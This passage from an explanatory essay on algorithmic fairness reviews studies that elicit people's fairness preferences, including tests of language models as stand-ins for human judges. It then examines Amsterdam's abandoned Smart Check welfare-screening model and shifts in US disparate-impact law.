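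*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try this on real people. Ten participants compared systems for diagnosing cancer, based on how many patients in every 100 each system got right and wrong. About 20 answers per person were enough to estimate the weights. One of the two least forgiving participants treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, while the most relaxed treated it as 1.8 times as bad. When participants compared 15 more pairs, the weights predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices, depending on the person. Nobody could say with full confidence, when asked directly, how much worse a missed cancer was.

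The participants could therefore choose fairly consistently without being able to state a ratio, although Ali and colleagues had no simpler method to compare theirs with. But the participants' weights differed. Their choices implied that eight of the ten would want a patient with a 20% risk classed as having cancer, and two would not.

That study did not compare groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness with a formula in which lower is better:

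(1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups).

The program first learns the weights on errors, using rules that have the same error rates in every group, so that gaps between groups cannot affect the answers. It then learns the weights on the gaps, and finally λ, which sets how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

The loan example shows how a few answers can determine such a weight. When a repaid loan earned 1 and a default cost 4, the most profitable rule earned 160 and left a gap of 45 points between the groups' true positive rates. Suppose a researcher asks one of the bank's directors to compare that rule with others that have no gap but earn less.

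| Profit of the rule with no gap | Director prefers | Profit she would give up per point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | No gap | At least 1.8 |
| 40 | 45-point gap | At most 2.7 |
| 60 | No gap | At least 2.2 |

After three questions, the researcher knows that closing the gap by one point is worth between 2.2 and 2.7 in profit to the director. The bank can use the middle of that range to score every available rule. The highest-scoring rule earns 60 by turning away 200 good prospects in group 1. The director might be appalled by this rule, but she had no chance to object because the questions mentioned only profit and the gap. Separate weights for each group's approvals could prevent this, but only if whoever designs the questions thinks to include them.

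### Learning who counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness depends on a measure of distance between individuals, which researchers have tried to learn from comparisons in the same way. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) proposed working out this distance from a human arbiter's judgements about a sample of people.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or person k?" Experts often find these easier than putting a number on similarity. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that experts are less reliable when the two distances are close. The chance that an expert picks k is

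exp(d(i, j)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)].

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks k 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either.

The distance combines the differences between two people, each with its own weight. For loan applicants, the squared distance might be three times the squared difference in income plus the squared difference in debt. The program starts from a rough estimate of the weights and adjusts it step by step to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people in the data grows.

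This proof assumes that there is a true distance and that experts depart from it only at random. If all the experts see a career break as a major difference between two job applicants, the program will learn that too. Ilvento assumed an arbiter "free of explicit biases", which an organisation would find hard to verify. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) suggests combining many people's judgements because each is subjective and noisy. That reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct a prejudice that most of the people share. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) points out that records of people's past judgements may be easier to obtain than new comparisons. But those records may contain the bias that the organisation wants to remove.

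### Models that vote for people

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Favouring the neediest recipients could mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year building an algorithm for these decisions with the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations.

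Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and when each last received a donation. A program turned each person's answers into a model of their priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten thought the learned model represented them better and five preferred their own rule.

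For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda voting rule combines these rankings. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Suppose five people's rankings count equally.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although three of the five people prefer A and a simple majority vote would have chosen it. Lee and colleagues picked the Borda rule because it is fairly simple and works well with imprecise estimates of people's preferences. Those are sensible reasons, but they do not settle whether a majority's favourite should lose to an option that nobody ranks last.

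The votes were not equal either. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the vote.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The staff's choices were evidently well short of the Pareto frontier. However, *WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm only with the staff's decisions and random choice. An algorithm designed by the staff alone might also have done better than choosing by hand, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from consulting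 everyone else.

### How far people agree

Older surveys usually asked people to choose between whole models. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) surveyed 837 Americans in December 2022. Each participant answered 20 questions, each showing two models' predictions for ten job applicants and asking which model was better. From the answers, Yokota and Nakao estimated how much each person valued seven measures of performance and fairness, and sorted the participants into five clusters with different priorities. Some of the differences may be noise, because 20 answers are not many for estimating seven overlapping weights. The sample was also 89% white and entirely employed.

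Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people much more freedom. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise and had each spend nearly two hours with a model that rated applicants in the German Credit data as good or bad risks. Participants chose which characteristics the model should not discriminate on, picked or invented a fairness measure for each, and set the largest gap they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of them and leaves out four who thought of fairness as using the right information to judge whether someone can afford a loan, because that view did not fit the task.

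The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a characteristic and a measure.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| The participant's own measure | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Demographic parity within groups that are alike on a relevant factor | 18 |
| Similar people get similar results | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Participants chose six characteristics to protect on average, and 15 participants included whether someone had a registered telephone. Only six of the 26 participants applied the same measure, or the same combination of measures, to every characteristic they chose. The other 20 varied the measure by characteristic, including one who used four different measures for four characteristics. Most of the measures that participants invented combined existing ones, which may be impossible to satisfy together. Ten participants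 had changed their priorities by the end of the session.

Counterfactual fairness, the most popular measure, is weaker than its name suggests. In this study, it meant that changing one characteristic, such as age, while keeping everything else the same should not change the result. A bank could pass that test perfectly by leaving age out of the model, but leaving out a characteristic did not protect the students in DUO's checks. People may choose a measure for what they hope it will prevent, and a program that records only their choice cannot detect that they misunderstood the measure.

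These 26 people do not represent borrowers in general, because most were under 30 and nearly all had a degree. But the study shows how much variety a survey can miss if it records only each person's favourite measure.

### How the question affects the answer

Luo and colleagues' participants were strict. For example, they would accept an average gap of only 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign and other workers. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, seem to have found the opposite. They surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on prison sentences, mortgages, health insurance and jobs. Between 68% and 80% put accuracy ahead of fairness, depending on the decision.

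Participants in the two studies answered very different questions. Luo and colleagues asked how much unfairness people would tolerate, without attaching any loss of accuracy to a stricter limit. Bosri and colleagues offered four options, from a system that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody and is highly incorrect. Few people think of brunettes as a privileged group, and a highly incorrect system is of little use to anyone. Bosri and colleagues chose the neutral word "favors" to reduce the pressure on participants to give a respectable answer, and they accept that other wording might change the results. Few people chose the most efficient option in Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' survey about rides to court for black and white residents.

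One person could sincerely give all three answers, so averaging them into a single weight on fairness and using it for a new decision would be a mistake. Priorities also varied between decisions in Bosri and colleagues' survey. When fairness conflicted with hiding whose data had trained the system, 76% of respondents chose fairness for hiring, but 60% chose privacy for mortgages.

Even the same person can give different answers to the same problem. When one member of the food charity's staff compared pairs of organisations, she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons, because it reflected what mattered most in practice. A participant from a recipient organisation trusted his written rule instead, because he thought policy should follow principles,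 although it predicted only 76% of his later choices and his learned model predicted 90%. Under metric elicitation, his departures from the rule would count as evidence of his values, but he saw them as lapses.

### Language models as stand-ins

Surveys are slow, so an organisation might ask a language model the questions instead. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such models' answers match people's. The researchers used the answers of 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Each person judged ten divisions, either by saying whether their share was acceptable or by deciding whether to swap it for another pirate's. The researchers gave each model the same questions in the same order.

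The models' answers matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Each judgement was in effect a yes or a no, so random guessing would match about half the time. No model could have matched everyone, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. Larger and more advanced models did not match people more often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest one tested, reached 61%. The models generally applied stricter standards than people did. Some people accepted a swap that would help someone else at their own expense, but the models almost never did.

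Training two of the models on the human answers mainly taught them to give the most common answer. Using such a model in place of people would hide the minority views that a consultation is meant to bring out. The experiment was about dividing goods, so a model might do better or worse at judging whether a lender's error rates are fair, and an organisation would still have to ask people to find out.

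### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Hiranandani and colleagues say that the judge in metric elicitation can be an expert, a group of experts or everyone who uses a service. For an online service, they suggest running two models side by side and treating the one users engage with more as preferred. Different judges could produce very different criteria, and engagement is hardly a judgement about fairness.

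At the food charity, the people who ate the food had no vote. For privacy reasons, the charity did not hold their contact details, and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about the process to weigh its effects on everyone involved. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Almost all the participants were white, and they decided among themselves how much each role should count, so a group that had not been invited could not argue for a larger share.

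The questions also limit what people can ask for. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences can hinder progress towards social justice. A parent who compares two ways of allocating places cannot use the comparison to ask for more good schools. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that most projects consult people about particular settings but do not let them make the key design decisions.

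Supporters of these methods can reply that every system already contains weights, even if nobody has stated them. If a bank records whom it asked, what they preferred and how it combined the answers, people can object to each step. For example, it is easy to criticise the omission of food recipients because Lee and colleagues reported it.

The food charity's experience partly supports this reply. When staff saw one another's models, they discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others favoured large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but only some did. One volunteer learned that the staff gave little weight to poverty and income, the factors she cared about most. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less.

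The reply works only if the organisation publishes the details and is willing to change the result. If a bank says only that its criterion reflects what its customers want, a rejected applicant may find the criterion harder to challenge than an ordinary business decision.

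## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Few organisations have tried as hard to make such a model fair. The city kept protected characteristics out of it, consulted academics and welfare recipients, chose a fairness criterion, tested the model for bias and retrained it after finding some.

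The city also let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, check the work with tests the newsroom wrote. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the tests and returned the totals. According to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was probably the first arrangement of its kind. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but that the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

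### The aim and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

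Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The government resigned over it in 2021.

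The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

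The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This category was broader than fraud, and the city admitted that staff had interpreted it subjectively. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply the label to migrants, the model could learn to do the same. The records were also unusual in that more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider welfare population.

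### One model under four measures

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A false positive here is an applicant the model flagged whose application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
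| False positive rate: false positives as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share: false positives as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: false positives as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Demographic parity would require equal values in the first row, and equalised odds would require them in the second. The last row is 100% minus precision, so predictive parity would require equal values there too. The third row, the false positive share, is not part of any of the five criteria defined earlier.

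The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were therefore correct more often. But among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that unjustified investigations do harm and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

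*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) contains a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, that leads to the same measure. Users first decide whether to compare selections or errors, and whether they trust the labels. They then decide whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. If it punishes them, users choose whose position matters most. If they choose everybody, whether or not they deserve the intervention, the tree leads to the false positive share. If they choose the people who face the intervention, it leads to the false discovery rate, and if they choose those who do not deserve it, it leads to the false positive rate.

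The city's measure, the false positive share, can be equal for two groups even when the last of these, the false positive rate, is not. The share equals the rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that needed no investigation, which was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, it would have fully met its criterion. But the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, so a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who needed none. Someone who thinks the burden falls on individuals who did nothing wrong, rather than on the group as a whole, has a reason to prefer the false positive rate.

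The false positive share is easier to calculate, though, because an agency can work it out from the people it flagged and the size of each group. The false positive rate also depends on people whose cases the agency never checked.

Both measures are only as reliable as the labels they use. The handbook's tree directs users who do not trust their labels to counterfactual fairness instead of error rates. Amsterdam doubted its labels but still used an error measure. This is understandable, since counterfactual fairness needs a causal model that nobody had, but it means that all the city's bias figures depend on what investigators considered suspicious.

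### Testing the model and the caseworkers

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by the false positive share, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

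The city then applied the test to its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training record counted. It gave less weight to records of non-Western applicants who needed investigation and more weight to records of those who did not. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

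Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants needed investigation. Reweighting gives the 60 non-Western applicants who needed investigation a weight of 0.83 each and the other 40 a weight of 1.25. Among Western applicants, the 40 who needed investigation get 1.25 each and the other 60 get 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group needs investigation. The model doesn't use nationality as an input, but training on the weighted data makes it less likely to penalise traits that are merely more common among non-Western applicants.

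The reweighting relies on what Friedler and colleagues call the "we're all equal" assumption, under which the difference in the records is misleading. The city had no independent record of who had needed investigation, so it could not tell whether reweighting was correcting unfair labels or distorting accurate data.

The correction worked by the city's own criterion. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters the project could continue because the model was fair.

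Other gaps remained or grew. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference increased after reweighting. The city later confirmed that it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis, so staff could not have noticed this difference.

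Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He added that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences.

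Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations went up, although the city had wanted fewer. Flagged applications were barely more likely to need investigating than those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

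The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first two claims are hard to accept as they stand because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports published the totals behind its own findings.

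However, "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, or about 18 more women wrongly flagged, which could easily be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer, and de Koning wanted another 12 months.

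Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. In April 2024, the city council agreed to drop the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the reweighting that, when groups' base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The impossibility theorems show only that certain fairness criteria cannot all be met together. Several gaps could still narrow at once, and the first model's figures show how.

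| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in points | First model | After dismissing a tenth of non-Dutch flags at random | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.6 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

Randomly dismissing flags would remove the same proportion of correct and incorrect ones, so three of the gaps would narrow and the fourth would stay the same. This would be a poor policy, because the city would miss some real errors and treat people differently by nationality, but it is enough to refute "always". A perfect model would narrow all four gaps, as would some imperfect ones, so better inputs are worth looking for before anyone accepts a trade-off.

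The two measures begin to conflict closer to equality. If the city kept dismissing flags until the false positive shares matched, any further step towards equal false positive rates would push the shares apart again. Lighthouse Reports is right that a model with false positives could not have satisfied both measures, given the different base rates. The trade-off it observed was also real, but the false discovery gap grew because of this particular correction, not because the mathematics required it.

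The same goes for parents. No theorem implies that parents must lose when migrants gain, although Lighthouse Reports also calls the trade-off between groups unavoidable. The city adjusted the model for one characteristic and did not control how this affected the others. If it had measured parenthood, it might have found a set of weights that served both groups better, or learned that none existed.

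### What went wrong technically

The model flagged too many applications because it had learned from records in which more than half needed investigation, so its scores were far too high for ordinary applicants. If 50% of applications in the training data and 7% of new ones truly needed investigation, and the inputs were equally informative in both, a new application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only applications with a real chance above 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. These figures are uncertain because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

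The reversed bias is harder to explain. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, and weights chosen to cancel a gap in the earlier group could then have created the opposite gap in the later one. Chance may also have played a part. Raising the threshold would not necessarily have helped, because it changes how many people the model flags in each group without correcting what the model has learned about them.

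These failures show that passing a bias test on one year's applications was weak evidence of how the model would treat the next year's, though the task may still have been technically possible. A cautious city could have checked the scores against a random sample of new applications, reset the threshold and run the model in the background for longer before letting it affect anyone.

### Disputes that a better model would not have ended

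Some of the opposition had little to do with the threshold. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the plan lacked democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead.

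The two sides were partly counting different things. The council counted fraud, while the city counted any application with errors serious enough to investigate, including mistakes that could later put the applicant in debt. Even if they had agreed on a figure, they could still have disagreed about how many people's privacy it is worth invading to find one error. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project and thought the group was too emotional. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said everyone had distrusted the project from the start.

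In November 2023 De Zwart advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. The pilot's results support him on usefulness, though a better pilot could have answered that objection. He also objected in principle to a city using data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which no pilot could have answered. The city could reply that Smart Check assessed applications people had already submitted, not their future conduct, but the model still judged those applications by how other people's cases had turned out. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied.

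Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected to how the city had made the decision. Councillors learned of the project in March 2023, after years of work, and she thought the city was informing them rather than asking them. She was glad that staff had followed so many protocols, but thought these had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach.

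The decision to stop also involved a value judgement. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No sample of applications could provide that certainty, however fair the model. Requiring it in effect placed the whole burden of proof on the algorithm, which is defensible after the childcare scandal but was not a statistical necessity.

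### Back to the caseworkers

Nobody required the caseworkers to meet the same condition. When the pilot ended, the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back was also a decision, even if it felt like "no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Van der Vliet did not dispute that the old process discriminated, and added that the Participation Council had always said so.

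The comparison means that stopping Smart Check left the original problem unsolved. It does not prove that the city should have kept the model, which was no clear improvement on the caseworkers in the pilot. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias altogether because everyone has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This design is sensible because random checks reveal how often errors occur among applicants nobody suspected, so the city could compare groups without relying on the caseworkers' suspicions. A separate report on human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center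 story.

Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again, though he thought it might just be too early. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants agencies to stop using them before a ban takes effect, according to an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials (Van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

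Concern about unequal treatment in Dutch benefits enforcement has continued since Smart Check ended. In October 2026, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, had found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The UWV's board had received the analysis the previous December.

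## What law and technical standards settle and what they leave open

No law required Amsterdam to use a particular fairness criterion. But legislators and courts had long ago decided some of the questions the city faced, such as whether a practice can be unlawful when nobody meant to discriminate. The United States and the European Union have answered these questions differently, and since 2025 the US federal government has been undoing many of its answers.

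### Intent and effect in American law

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by refusing to interview women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, which may be unlawful without adequate justification.

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from a 1971 case, Griggs v. Duke Power. The electricity company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. The requirements shut out more black workers than white workers, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, saying the law requires employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment".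 In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps in such a case, which are broadly similar in employment, housing and credit. Suppose the loan example involves mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act covers, and a rejected applicant from group 2 sues the bank.

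| What someone must show | Who must show it | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The practice causes a disparity | The applicant | The model approves 36% of group 1 and 23% of group 2 |
| The practice serves a legitimate business need | The bank | The scores predict repayment, and each score means the same in both groups |
| An alternative would serve that need with a smaller disparity | The applicant | A second model makes the same number of mistakes and approves 32% and 27% |

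A gap in approval rates therefore means the bank must justify its model, but does not by itself make the model unlawful. No step requires equal error rates, so the bank could lose because of the second model, even though its own model satisfies equalised odds and the second does not. The doctrine settles which gap counts as evidence, but judges and agencies still decide how large the gap must be, how good the justification must be and how closely an alternative must match the original.

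### The four-fifths rule

The employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces Title VII, contain the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

The rule does not bind lenders, but an employer that interviewed people at the approval rates in the loan example, 23% for group 2 and 36% for group 1, would have a ratio of 0.64, well below the 0.8 threshold. It could reach 0.8 by selecting 58 more people from group 2, or by rejecting 73 more from group 1, which would help nobody. The second model has a ratio of 0.84 and would pass.

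The guidelines also allow exceptions. The agencies may disregard a larger gap if it rests on very few people, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Suppose an employer interviews 36% of 10,000 men and 33% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.92, which passes easily, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. One cannot tell from the ratio whether 300 fewer interviews for women matter in practical terms. The rule helps identify cases that deserve a closer look, so a developer who builds it into software as a definition of fairness is using it for a different purpose.

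### The legal risk of separate thresholds

To meet most fairness criteria at the lowest cost, an organisation must use a different threshold for each group. Congress has largely ruled this out for American employers. The U.S. Code (2011) prohibits them from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before this ban, the United States Employment Service ranked people who took its aptitude test only against others of their own race.

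Other corrections can carry legal risk too. In Ricci v. DeStefano, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide whom to promote, and white firefighters did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

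Choosing between two models before anyone has applied is different, since nobody has yet earned a place under the rejected one. But the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the federal government, holds in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company could break the law by picking a model because it narrows a racial gap, even if it uses one threshold for everybody.

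Under the same opinion, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap can support an inference of discrimination. An employer that finds such an alternative therefore seems to risk a lawsuit whether or not it adopts the alternative.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as the law firm Cooley reports in *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department also repealed its disparate-impact rule for organisations that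 receive federal funds.

Lending followed when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Education Department rescinded its rule the same month (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer bring disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The housing department has proposed deleting its regulation and leaving the question to the courts. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself covers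 disparate impact, so deleting the regulation would not end liability for mortgages.

The Office of Legal Counsel made the fullest argument for the retreat from disparate-impact liability in a June 2026 opinion. It reasoned that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, so employers who fear liability will start to hire by race to keep their numbers even. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should be used only to uncover probable intentional discrimination, which would change what each side has to prove.

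| | 1978 guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | Evidence, usually from a formal study, that the test relates to performance in the job | That the test is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose |
| Which alternative counts | One that is "substantially equally valid" with less adverse impact | One that is equally effective, including in its cost |
| Who must trace the cause of the gap | The employer, by examining each part of its process | The person suing |

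Under the guidelines, an employer whose tool had an adverse impact would need evidence that it predicts job performance, while the opinion requires only a plausible connection to the job. The opinion counts 34 "essential" items that an employer has to document in one common type of study, and many employers would struggle to produce them. But the lighter standard would also excuse weak tools, which is a real concern because Narayanan found little independent testing of hiring software.

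The two texts also differ on how much worse an alternative may perform than the original. Black and colleagues read the existing cases as allowing an alternative to be slightly less effective or to cost the company something. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks an employer may refuse an alternative whenever its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Upstart and its monitor had such a debate over Upstart's lending model, so by this reasoning the company could have refused.

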